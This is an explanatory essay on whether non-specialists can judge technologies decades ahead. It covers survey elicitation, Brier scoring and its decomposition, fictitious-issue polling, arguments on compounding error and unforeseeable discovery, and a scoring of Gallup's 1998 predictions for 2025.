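# Can non-specialists judge technologies several decades ahead? What elicitation and forecasting research shows

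## What kind of judgement is meant and how it can be checked

In April 2010 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, telephoned 1,546 adults and asked them about developments that might occur in the next 40 years. These included computers that could converse just like human beings, a cure for cancer, and an end to the manufacture of petrol cars. Respondents said whether each would definitely happen, probably happen, probably not happen or definitely not happen. *Life in 2050* (2010) reports that at most 4% gave no answer on each of these three items, though hardly any of the respondents can have known much about computing, oncology or car manufacture.

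*Elicitation* is a structured way of getting people to state their beliefs about an uncertain quantity. Pollsters use it with random samples, usually offering worded answers, as Pew does. Risk analysts use it with panels of specialists, usually asking for probabilities or ranges, when they need figures for earthquakes, volcanoes or threats to the food supply and have little data. Bolger and Wright (2016) point out in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* that past data help less as the time horizon (the number of years between a forecast and the date it refers to) grows, so planners must rely more on judgement. These long-range judgements are also the hardest to check. Researchers disagree about whether people with no professional knowledge of a technology can usefully judge it several decades ahead, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the pollster asked and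 whom.

### Prediction, assessment and attitude

A prediction is a statement that something will or will not be true by a given date. If a respondent says that petrol cars will be out of production by 2050, someone can check in 2050 whether that was right. An assessment is a judgement of how a whole system would behave once it existed, such as whether a power grid running on wind and sun would stay reliable, what it would cost, and who would be worse off. An attitude is what the respondent wants or would accept.

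Pew Research Center has asked for all three kinds of judgement, sometimes in one telephone call. In the interviews behind its *Survey Questions* (2014), people first said how likely it was that patients would receive custom-made organs within 50 years, then whether it would be a change for the better or worse if lifelike robots became the main carers for the elderly, and finally whether they would personally ride in a driverless car.

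Only the prediction can be scored directly. Robots may never become the main carers, in which case an assessment of that future can't be compared with any outcome. If they do, "better" still depends on whose life one measures and by what. In the 2010 survey, Pew told respondents that the population of the United States would grow by about 100 million by 2050 and asked whether this would benefit or harm the country. A census can check the growth but not the benefit. An assessment can often be broken into predictions, such as the hours of blackout per year or the price of a unit of electricity if the grid is built, but somebody has to do this before the survey, and a remainder (is the price worth paying?) is an attitude. No later event can show an attitude to be mistaken, although "would you ride in one?" is partly a forecast of one's own behaviour, which people sometimes get wrong.

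Researchers can easily mix the tasks without noticing. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an early long-range Delphi survey. In a Delphi survey, anonymous respondents answer a questionnaire over repeated rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), RAND asked participants for breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Participants may have left a breakthrough off such a list because they thought it impossible, or merely because they thought it unimportant.

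### Who is answering

"Non-specialist" means anyone without professional knowledge of the technology in question, which covers several different groups. The general public is the population that a random telephone sample reaches. The educated public has degrees but no particular practice in forecasting. Skilled generalists do have that practice, and the best known are *superforecasters*, people with a top record for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Experts outside their field, such as a nuclear physicist asked about batteries, also count as non-specialists. Domain experts are people whose training or work is in the subject of the question.

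Bolger and Wright distinguish substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, from normative expertise, which is command of the method. In forecasting, normative expertise mostly means the ability to express uncertainty in probabilities. A battery chemist may have a great deal of substantive expertise but not know how a 5% chance differs from a 15% one. A superforecaster typically has normative expertise but little knowledge of the subject, and a member of the public who answers a telephone poll probably has little of either.

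In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the questions whose answers are now known, while a sample of the educated public was far less accurate than either, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Treating superforecasters and the public as one group of non-specialists therefore lets people argue both that non-specialists can forecast and that they cannot, and each side is right about the group it cites.

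The word "expert" also needs careful definition. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, compared specialists with generalists on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In the 1988 round, forecasters counted as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons if they agreed that the subject had filled a good portion of their career, and four of thirteen did. The 1997 standard was stricter and required experts to have written articles or other analyses on the topic. Eleven of 34 forecasters qualified on nuclear weapons and nine on border changes, and the same person could be an expert on one question and a non-expert on the next. Tetlock and colleagues describe the comparison group as sophisticated generalists, so results about them do not carry over to a random sample of adults.

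### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In the form most researchers now use, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1. (Brier's own version ran from 0 to 2 because it counted "rain" and "no rain" separately.) Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

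Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast whether three technologies will be in commercial use by the end of 2050: a laboratory-grown kidney, a hydrogen-powered airliner and a fusion power station. Anna doesn't know which will succeed, but she thinks about one in three such projects does, so she gives each a probability of about one in three. Ben is an enthusiast and gives all three high probabilities, the highest to the kidney. At the end of 2050, only the kidney is in commercial use.

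| | Kidney (arrived) | Airliner (did not) | Fusion (did not) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.330 |
| Ben, with lower numbers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.057 |

Ben's score is 0.33, the average of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.49. Anna's score is better, even though Ben put the right technology first. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Anna's is perfect, because she gave each technology a one in three chance and one of the three arrived. Ben's probabilities add up to 2.3 expected arrivals, when there was only one. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Ben showed it by giving the technology that arrived his highest probability, while Anna gave all three the same probability.

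The arithmetic for this sorts the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability, and then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination, in the measure statisticians call "resolution", is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, here 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, and depends only on the events. The score is calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty, so Anna's is 0 − 0 + 0.222 = 0.222 and Ben's is 0.330 − 0.222 + 0.222 = 0.330. Ben's knowledge improved his score by the maximum possible, 0.222, but his optimism worsened it by 0.330.

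Ben's fault is less serious than Anna's because it can be corrected. Anyone who had seen him overshoot on earlier questions could have lowered his numbers, as in the last row of the table, and got an excellent forecast. Anna gave all three technologies the same number, so no adjustment can reveal which one is promising. A public that is wildly optimistic about everything might therefore still be worth asking, provided that it is more optimistic about the technologies that are more likely to succeed.

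Three questions are far too few to measure anyone's calibration. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through a more realistic set of 64 forecasts, in which 30 of the events happened. The calibration error is small, 0.012, even though two of the eight events given a probability of zero happened. But discrimination is only 0.061, against an uncertainty of 0.249, so the Brier score is 0.199. Stating the overall frequency every time would have scored 0.249. Decent forecasting is often only a modest improvement on knowing nothing about the individual case.

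### Simple rules to beat

A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If one of twenty technologies arrives by the deadline, a person who assigns each a probability of zero scores 0.05, which looks excellent even though they failed to predict the one that arrived. Meteorologists therefore distinguish accuracy from skill, which the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as accuracy relative to some unskilled reference forecast.

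The simplest reference for technology is the no-change forecast, which assumes that things stay as they are. It gives each of the three technologies above a probability of zero and scores 0.333, almost the same as Ben's stated numbers, despite his insight about the kidney.

When a quantity has been changing steadily, a forecast of no change is too easy to beat. The fair benchmark is trend extrapolation, which carries the past rate of change forward. If a device's price has been falling by 10% a year and continues to do so for 25 years, it ends at about 7% of where it began, and the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of fourteen. Anyone with a chart of past prices can extrapolate the trend without knowing anything about the device. A human forecaster adds something only by foreseeing when the trend will change, and the National Research Council warns that extrapolation fails when the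 forces behind the trend change.

A reference forecast can also be too strong. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters with a rule that always stated the true frequency of change over the following 5, 10 or 25 years. Nobody could have known that frequency in 1988, so losing to the rule does not show poor judgement. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* suggests another baseline, a poll of broadly educated people at the time of the original forecast. On this view, even mediocre answers from non-specialists are useful, because they show how much of the specialists' success was possible without specialist knowledge.

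### What averaging can do

Polls and panels report the judgements of groups, and a group's average is often more accurate than most of its members. Suppose a technology will arrive in 2050, and people's guesses scatter around 2040 with a typical spread of 15 years. Each guess then contains a shared error of ten years and a personal one. The expected squared error of the average of *k* independent guesses is 10² + 15²/*k*. One person typically misses by 18 years. The average of a thousand people misses by about ten, and adding more people would barely reduce that. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), the classic conditions for a group to do reliably better are that its judgements are largely unbiased and independent. People who have read the same newspapers meet neither condition very well, and specialists who trained together may be even worse off. In an example from *Decision System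 Engineering* (2026), twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would, while their random noise falls to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel looks far surer than it should. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) adds that errors can now also be shared because many people consult the same few AI models before they answer. A poll's published margin of error does not include shared errors. Pew's 3 percentage points in 2010 measure only how closely the sample matches what all Americans would have answered.

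### Why there is so little evidence at 30 or 40 years

Judgements about the distant future are hard to check because the results take decades to arrive. Answers to Pew's 2010 questions cannot be scored until 2050. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1997 could be scored only in 2022, and he had collected few of them because hardly anyone expected to find skill at that range. The delay also deprives forecasters of practice. A meteorologist learns by the next morning whether it rained, but nobody makes enough 40-year forecasts in a lifetime to learn from the results.

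Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for old forecasts whose dates had passed and found that it could learn little from them. Many were too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Others were precise, but later statistics did not always measure the same thing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000, but one of the two sources that a later study found for checking it counted from age 15.

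Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities. At best they wrote "likely" or "possibly", words that different readers take to mean very different odds. Open Philanthropy describes how American military chiefs in 1961 gave the planned Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant three to one against, but President Kennedy seems to have read it as encouragement. Pew's "probably will happen" is similarly ambiguous. Anyone computing a Brier score for the 2010 respondents will first have to decide what probability they meant by it.

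## The case that judgements forty years ahead are meaningless

People may call such judgements meaningless for different reasons. They may think that respondents make up their answers on the spot, that the future depends on discoveries nobody can foresee, that errors multiply along a chain of assumptions, or that nobody has had enough practice to become skilled at forecasting so far ahead. Only the first objection is specific to non-specialists, while the other three apply just as much to engineering professors.

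### Respondents invent their answers

In a survey published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act, a law that did not exist, and a third of them took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them, and 26 to 31% offered an opinion. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviewed both experiments, along with older ones in which students rated imaginary ethnic groups. Survey researchers call an answer a pseudo-opinion when the respondent had no view on the question before hearing it.

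How many people give opinions on invented issues depends heavily on how easy it is to decline. When the American interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion, the share taking sides fell from about a third to about a tenth. Sturgis and Smith (2010; a different Smith) ran a British version, reported in *Fictitious issues revisited*. Interviewers visited people at home in 2006 and asked how far they supported one of two invented bills, a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill. Only 15% took a side on the first and 11% on the second. But a fifth to a quarter of respondents chose "neither support nor oppose", probably in many cases to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. A pollster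 who keeps only respondents who call themselves interested in a subject may therefore end up with a larger share of made-up opinions.

These respondents guessed what the bill was about and answered on that basis, rather than at random. Labour supporters were more favourable than others to the Agricultural Trade Bill, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that they took it for a measure to help poor countries. Any hint in the question then strongly affects the answers. When the polling company YouGov revived the question about the Public Affairs Act, 18% of Britons had a view on it, as Jones reported in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* Labour voters split almost evenly, with 12% for repeal and 11% against. Among Labour voters who heard that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. Among those who heard the same about Labour politicians, 19% were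 for it and 4% against. The groups were small, but the answers differed in the direction one would expect.

People give unstable answers about real policies as well as fictitious laws. The political scientist Philip Converse used a panel of American voters who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The correlation between a person's answers two years apart was only 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts it fully. Converse doubted that so many people had really changed their minds, because the national totals hardly moved and changes in opposite directions would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, but if opinions were gradually changing,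 we would expect them to agree less.

Converse proposed that the public consisted of people with fixed opinions and people who guessed afresh each time. Suppose 40 people in 100 switch sides between two interviews. If guessers pick a side at random, half of them will switch, so there must be 80 guessers and only 20 people with fixed opinions. The 60 who gave the same answer twice are then those 20 plus 40 guessers who repeated themselves by chance. In a third interview, the switchers' answers should therefore bear no relation to their previous ones, while the repeaters' answers should correlate with their previous ones at about one third. On the power and housing question, Converse's version of this model fitted the data almost perfectly.

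Later researchers, including Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, reanalysed the same panel and argued that people had real attitudes but gave different answers from one interview to the next because the questions were vaguely worded. Smith concludes that there is probably a continuum, from no attitude at all through loose, changeable attitudes to settled ones. The dispute matters for forecasting because averaging removes personal errors but not shared ones. A poll's average will reveal people's beliefs if they have real ones, but only the effect of the wording if most answers are guesses prompted by it.

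*Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture* (De Best-Waldhober and Daamen, 2006) reports a Dutch study of opinions on a future technology, carbon capture and storage, which catches the carbon dioxide from fuel before it reaches the air and buries it. In late 2004, 327 people were asked to grade six versions of the technology from 1 to 10. Depending on the version, 60 to 91% of respondents said they had not heard of it, yet 63 to 77% graded it anyway. Within twelve minutes they graded the same technologies again, after either reading a little information or doing an irrelevant and annoying task. The first grade accounted for only 9% of the variation in the second, a correlation of 0.3, which is about as low as Converse had found over two years. Among respondents who had only done the annoying task, the average grade fell for four of the six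 technologies.

At the same time, 995 other people completed an information-choice questionnaire, a method Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s for a national debate about electricity. Respondents first learned what the decision was and why these options were on the list. They were asked which version of carbon capture would be best for cutting Dutch emissions by 20% by 2030, some 25 years ahead. They then read 8 to 12 consequences of each option, one at a time, and rated each consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage). They graded each option only after rating its consequences, and then chose one.

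Small gas-fed fuel cells in towns, for instance, scored +6.5 for their effect on the climate and −3.9 for price, because households would pay about a fifth more and businesses about half more. Their overall grade was 6.5. Fourteen experts from ministries, companies, research institutes and an environmental group supplied the facts. Seven experts checked the result, psychologists rewrote it in plain language, and an independent committee checked it again. The researchers then tested it on 23 teenagers from a lower school track and 100 ordinary citizens.

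The facts changed the grades, though not dramatically. Uninformed respondents had given all the coal-based options failing grades. Informed respondents gave coal power stations with capture 6.2 and hydrogen from coal 6.3, where a 6 is a bare pass in Dutch schools. For each option, between 1% and 6% found it so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it. People's ratings of the separate consequences explained their overall grades only moderately, so either the list left out some considerations that mattered to them or they had not quite made up their minds. In *I reject your reality and substitute my own!*, a paper on a knowledge test about carbon storage, Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel (2013) concluded that knowing more hardly improved people's attitudes.

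De Best-Waldhober and Daamen call the uninformed grades "totally worthless" for predicting future public opinion. That is fair for attitudes, which is what they measured, but it doesn't show that uninformed people cannot predict whether a technology will arrive. A superforecaster asked about an unfamiliar treaty also has no view before reading the question, and forms one on the spot from general knowledge, such as how often treaties of that kind fail. The value of an improvised forecast depends on whether the knowledge behind it is related to the outcome. People have nothing to draw on when asked about the "Public Affairs Act", but for "a cure for cancer by 2050" they have quite a lot, including decades of news about cures that did not come.

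The information-choice questionnaire is a partial remedy at best. *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij, 2009) presents it as a way to obtain more stable opinions, and there is good reason to expect that it does, but a stable opinion can still be wrong. The respondents who graded fuel cells had read that the technology would probably not be possible on such a scale before 2020, and that experts expected the necessary advances by then without being certain of them. Any error in this expert forecast would have carried over into the respondents' judgements, however carefully they read.

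In 2010 the Dutch government abandoned a plan to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht after fierce local opposition. This is also rough evidence against the conclusion that few Dutch people would object to carbon storage. It is not quite a fair test, because the researchers had asked a national sample about a national policy, and said that their results showed potential support among a fully informed public. Still, what people say about a technology after an hour with balanced facts is a poor guide to how they will respond to a proposal to use it under their homes.

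### Nobody can know today what people will discover later

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict this growth, because anyone who could say today what we will first learn tomorrow would already know it today. He concluded that no scientific method can predict the course of history.

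In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre used a Stone Age example to illustrate why people cannot predict an invention that nobody has thought of yet. Someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a listener asks what a wheel is. By describing a rim, spokes and a hub, the forecaster invents the wheel, so it is no longer a prediction. This is a serious difficulty for judging technologies forty years ahead, because someone who judges how a power grid will work in 2065 can include only the devices that people have already thought of.

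Nuclear energy is the standard historical case. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of the chain reaction within weeks. Rutherford knew the existing methods very well, but his forecast failed because nuclear power depended on a method that did not exist yet. A random member of the public might have done no worse.

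Popper himself drew the conclusion narrowly. He denied only that one can predict historical developments to the extent that new knowledge influences them. He did not deny that economists, for example, could predict what would happen under stated conditions. New knowledge will have little influence on much of what matters in 2065. Everyone who will be over 65 that year has already been born, so forecasts of their number depend mainly on death rates and migration. Buildings, dams and railway lines last for many decades, and many of those that people will use in 2065 already exist.

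Physical limits help too, but less than they seem to. Physicists have known since 1961 that an ordinary solar cell made of one material cannot turn much more than a third of sunlight into electricity. Engineers can exceed that limit by stacking several materials. A limit on one design is therefore not a limit on the whole technology, and telling the two apart takes some knowledge of the subject.

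People can also predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads within a thousand years, and others could have understood this without inventing anything. Most poll questions are of this kind. Pew, for example, asked about a cure for cancer, not about any particular molecule. Putting a sensible probability on such a statement requires knowing how often problems of similar difficulty have been solved in a similar time, which is on record. The cost of a technology may even fall at a steady rate for decades through small inventions that nobody foresaw. But "similar difficulty" can be impossible to judge when nobody knows what the solution will involve, and a steady trend can end when somebody discovers something better.

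Popper's argument is strongest against assessments of whole systems, which require the forecaster to describe how things will work. It is weaker against predictions of totals and trends, and it gives no reason to think that an honest probability is meaningless.

### Errors compound

The claim that a grid running on wind and sun will supply a country reliably at an acceptable price in 2065 might rest on eight assumptions: panels and turbines keep getting cheaper, storage keeps getting cheaper, planners approve the new lines, metals stay affordable, demand grows about as expected, interest rates stay moderate, no rival source undercuts wind and solar, and governments keep supporting them. If each assumption is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%.

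Each of the eight assumptions looks safe, but they are unlikely to all hold. Even if each were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all eight holding would be 43%. For even odds, each would have to be about 92% likely, and few people can claim that much confidence about anything in 2065.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between two bets. One was a simple draw with a 50% chance of winning. The other required them to draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48%. The difference was small here, but the error can be much larger for a technology scenario that depends on many assumptions. Vivid details tend to make a scenario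 more believable, even though each one adds an assumption and so makes the scenario less likely.

Errors compound over time in the same way. If a state of affairs has a 5% chance of being upset each year, it has a 13% chance of lasting 40 years. Similarly, someone who expects the cost of a device to fall by 5% a year will forecast that it falls to 13% of its starting level after 40 years. If the cost actually falls by 3% a year, it ends at 30%, more than twice the forecast. Over five years, the same mistake would make the forecast only about a tenth too low.

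The calculation is weak because it treats the eight assumptions as independent. Cheap storage, new power lines and political support might all depend on whether governments take climate change seriously. Suppose there is a 75% chance that they do. Each assumption is 98% likely if they do and 26% likely if they don't, so each is still 80% likely overall. But the chance that all eight hold is now 64%, not 17%. If we know only that each assumption is 80% likely, we can say very little about the chance that all eight hold. It is 80% if they always hold or fail together, and it can be zero if they conflict.

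Some forecasts don't need all their assumptions to hold. If there are four independent routes to cheap storage and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 76%. An analyst who studies each route closely may become pessimistic about all of them and overlook their combined chance of success. Someone who knows nothing about batteries, but thinks so much investment will probably produce a solution, may judge the odds more accurately.

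Forecasts of totals can also be more reliable than forecasts of their parts. If a system has ten components of equal cost, and the forecast for each is typically wrong by 40%, independent errors partly cancel and the total is typically wrong by only 13%. But shared causes, which make a chain of assumptions more likely to hold together, also correlate the errors and make the total less reliable. If the errors in the ten costs correlate at 0.5, the total is typically wrong by 30%, so most of the benefit is lost. A defender of long-range forecasts who claims both advantages in the same case therefore needs to show which assumptions move together and which do not.

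Multiplying the probabilities produces a forecast. Someone who works through the eight assumptions and says "17%" has said something meaningful, and over many such questions one could check whether about 17% of the scenarios came true. Compounding is an argument against confident and detailed forecasts, but it doesn't rule out modest ones.

### Nobody has had the practice

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau asked why some professions judge well and others badly. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots were among those who did well, while stockbrokers, parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts were among those who did poorly. Shanteau attributed the difference more to their tasks than to the people. Good judgement was more common where the problem repeated itself, the thing being judged stayed fairly constant,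 experts agreed about what they were looking at, and feedback was available. A forty-year technology forecast meets none of these conditions, although it can be broken down into smaller problems, which Shanteau also considered favourable.

Although Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Gary Klein had studied people, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions fast, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They listed long-term forecasts of political events and picking individual shares among the tasks that offer virtually no valid cues to learn.

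Forecasters need a lot of feedback to discover that they are overconfident. Suppose that events a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen 70% of the time. It takes about 80 resolved questions at that level to distinguish the gap clearly from luck (two standard errors). If the questions take 40 years to resolve, a forecaster who answered them all at 25 would learn of the error at 65. Even then, the results would provide less information than 80 independent ones, because a single war or breakthrough could have decided many of them together.

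Expertise in a technology does not make up for the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts. A battery chemist gets excellent feedback on batteries within weeks, but none on how batteries will have changed the electricity market in forty years. Bolger and Wright distinguish between how learnable a task is and whether it is part of the expert's normal work. They argue that many studies find experts wanting because the researchers set them tasks unlike anything they do professionally. This defence gives little support to experts' long-range forecasts, since there is hardly any profession in which people routinely make such forecasts and then find out how accurate they were. If lack of feedback were the only factor, the public would be at no disadvantage to specialists, but there would be little reason to trust either group's forecasts.

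Short-term forecasts may help with long-term ones in two ways. First, forecasters may be able to learn on short-range questions and apply the skill to long-range ones. There is no obvious reason why some habits of good short-range forecasters, such as starting from how often similar things happen and not saying 95% when they mean 75%, would stop helping at longer ranges. Second, short-term forecasts could help show whose long-term forecasts deserve more weight. Risk analysts already give experts test questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who did well. According to Bolger and Wright, Wilson, a contributor to the research they surveyed, suggests using short-term forecasts as test questions for longer-term ones. This works only if people who are good at short-term forecasting are also good at long-term forecasting. That has to be tested, and the 2022 tournament on threats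 to humanity was partly an attempt to do so.

Forecasters can also learn from other people's forecasts. No individual can collect 80 forty-year results, but a research field can, if earlier generations recorded their forecasts clearly enough. It might find, for instance, that engineers usually predict new energy sources too early, and correct for it. This would supply the missing feedback, but it would not help if Kahneman and Klein are right that the cues themselves are missing, because the old records would then show only how little anybody knew. Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, which trend extrapolation does not require.

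Experiments suggest that people do not always feel less sure about more distant events, so we cannot rely on their own doubts to warn us. Shiri Nussbaum, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (2006), started from the theory that people think of distant events in abstract terms and of near ones in concrete detail. They found that distance could increase confidence when a prediction followed from a general theory, and reduce it when the prediction depended on incidental details. In 1993, Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had similarly found that students became less confident about how they would perform on a task as it approached.

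These experiments looked much less than 40 years ahead, and some of the predictions were about the students' own performance, where nerves play a part. But the mechanism is plausible for technology. People can easily name concrete obstacles to opening a fusion power station next year. When they think about 2065, they overlook those obstacles and rely on the general idea that science makes progress. They can therefore be more confident in the 2065 forecast, even though they have less evidence for it.

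### What the records should show

Old forecasts can help to decide between these arguments because the arguments lead us to expect different things from them.

| If the main problem is that | the records should show that | and it would count against this if |
|---|---|---|
| respondents invent their answers | the public gave no higher probabilities to what happened than to what did not, and people who knew the subject did clearly better | people with no knowledge of the subject could still tell the likely from the unlikely |
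| nobody can foresee discoveries | forecasters did badly where the result turned on a new idea, and much better on populations, long-lived equipment and steady trends | forecasters did equally well on both |
| errors compound | accuracy fell steadily with the time horizon, and detailed scenarios came true far less often than their authors expected | forecasts at 25 years were about as good as forecasts at 5 |
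| nobody has had the practice | experts had little or no advantage at long range, and neither group reliably beat simple rules | people with good short-range records stayed ahead over decades |

The argument that the public invents its answers implies that people who have studied the technology should do better. It conflicts with the argument about practice, which implies that studying the technology should help very little because everyone lacks feedback. A critic who uses both arguments against a poll of non-specialists has to explain why anyone should ask specialists instead.

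## What Americans polled in 1998 expected of 2025

On 30 September and 1 October 1998, Gallup and *USA Today* telephoned 1,055 American adults and asked whether each of a list of developments would happen by 2025. About four in ten adults went online at the time, according to Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999). The deadline has passed, so this poll is the clearest test of how well a random sample of the public predicted technology more than 25 years ahead.

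The percentages below come from Evans and Saad's *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, Gallup's review of its 1998 poll. The majority counts as right if more than half of respondents expected something that happened, or if fewer than half expected something that didn't happen.

| By 2025 | Expected it | Majority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | Wrong | Drugs control the virus for life, but only a handful of patients have got rid of it |
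| A cure for cancer | 59% | Wrong | Cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year |
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | Wrong | Life expectancy is about 79, and roughly 3 Americans in 10,000 are 100 or older |
| Online shopping replaces stores | 56% | Wrong | About a sixth of retail spending is online |
| Widespread remote work | 52% | Arguable | Americans do about a quarter of their paid working days at home |
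| Space travel for ordinary Americans | 29% | Right | Few people have gone as passengers, and most were rich or had an invitation |
| Mass transit largely replaces cars | 38% | Right | Fewer than one commuter in twenty uses it |

The majority was right on two items and wrong on four. The verdict on remote work depends on whether "widespread" means a quarter of working days or most of them.

KGUN 9's *Throwback Poll*, from an Arizona television station, counts the online shopping prediction as broadly right because e-commerce has transformed retail. Respondents did get the direction right, since online sales were well under 1% of the total in 1998. But as KGUN 9 words it, the prediction was that internet shopping would replace most stores, and that has not happened. If Gallup had asked whether a tenth of retail spending would be online by 2025, a majority saying yes would have been clearly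 right.

A respondent who expected no change would have answered no to all seven questions. Six of those answers would have been right, and the seventh, on remote work, is arguable. That respondent would therefore have been more accurate than the majority on technology.

### A share of respondents is not a probability

Gallup's respondents said only whether they expected a cure for AIDS, not how likely they thought it was, so the 60% who said yes should not be read as a 60% chance. If every respondent had raised their estimate from 45% to 55%, the share saying yes could have gone from zero to 100%. If people say yes when they think something is more likely than not, 60% saying yes is compatible with an average probability anywhere from 30% (those who said yes barely lean that way and everyone else is certain there will be no cure) to 80% (those who said yes are certain and everyone else is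 nearly undecided).

Nobody can therefore compute a proper Brier score for the 1998 public. If we treat the shares as probabilities anyway, the score is 0.27 on the six items other than remote work. The no-change forecast scores a perfect 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

Some people also seem inclined to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. In 1999 Pew Research Center asked half of its sample whether China would become a rival superpower to the United States within 50 years, and 67% said that it definitely or probably would. It asked the other half whether the United States would remain the world's only superpower, and 44% thought so. The two predictions can't both be true, but the shares who agreed with them add up to 111%. A majority of 52% or 56% is therefore weak evidence that most people held the belief before they were asked about it.

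### Politics and disease

The majority did better on social and political questions. According to KGUN 9, 74% expected gay marriage to be commonplace by 2025. Evans and Saad report that 69% expected the country to have elected a Black president, 66% expected it to have elected a woman president, and 76% expected a deadly new disease to emerge. All of these had happened by 2025 except the election of a woman president.

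The forecast about gay marriage is the most impressive of these. No American state allowed it in 1998, so simply forecasting no change would have been wrong. Wishful thinking can't explain the answer either, because only about a third of Americans or fewer were in favour in Gallup's 1996 and 1999 polls, so many respondents must have predicted a change they opposed. The forecast of a woman president was narrowly wrong. Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, and with slightly different luck the majority would have been right about all four.

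If we add three more questions, on self-employment, alien contact and a nuclear strike, there are thirteen that can be marked without much argument.

| Expected by 2025 | Share | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly new disease | 76% | Yes |
| Gay marriage commonplace | 74% | Yes |
| Black president | 69% | Yes |
| Woman president | 66% | No |
| Routine life to 100 | 61% | No |
| Cure for AIDS | 60% | No |
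| Cure for cancer | 59% | No |
| Online shopping replaces stores | 56% | No |
| Nuclear strike | 48% | No |
| Mass transit replaces cars | 38% | No |
| Most people self-employed | 34% | No |
| Ordinary Americans travel in space | 29% | No |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | No |

The three events that happened were the three that the largest shares of people expected. In the terms of the Brier score, the public showed excellent discrimination, because it ranked those three above the other ten, but poor calibration, because its expectations were too high overall. Someone who predicted only the events that at least two-thirds of people expected would have been right about all thirteen.

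This result warrants caution because nobody in 1998 could have known which cutoff to use, and the percentages expecting a Black president and a woman president differ by only three points, about the margin of error. The list also omits an environmental catastrophe (66%), a global economic collapse (49%) and a full-scale war involving the United States (51%), because it is debatable whether the crash of 2008 or the invasion of Iraq counts.

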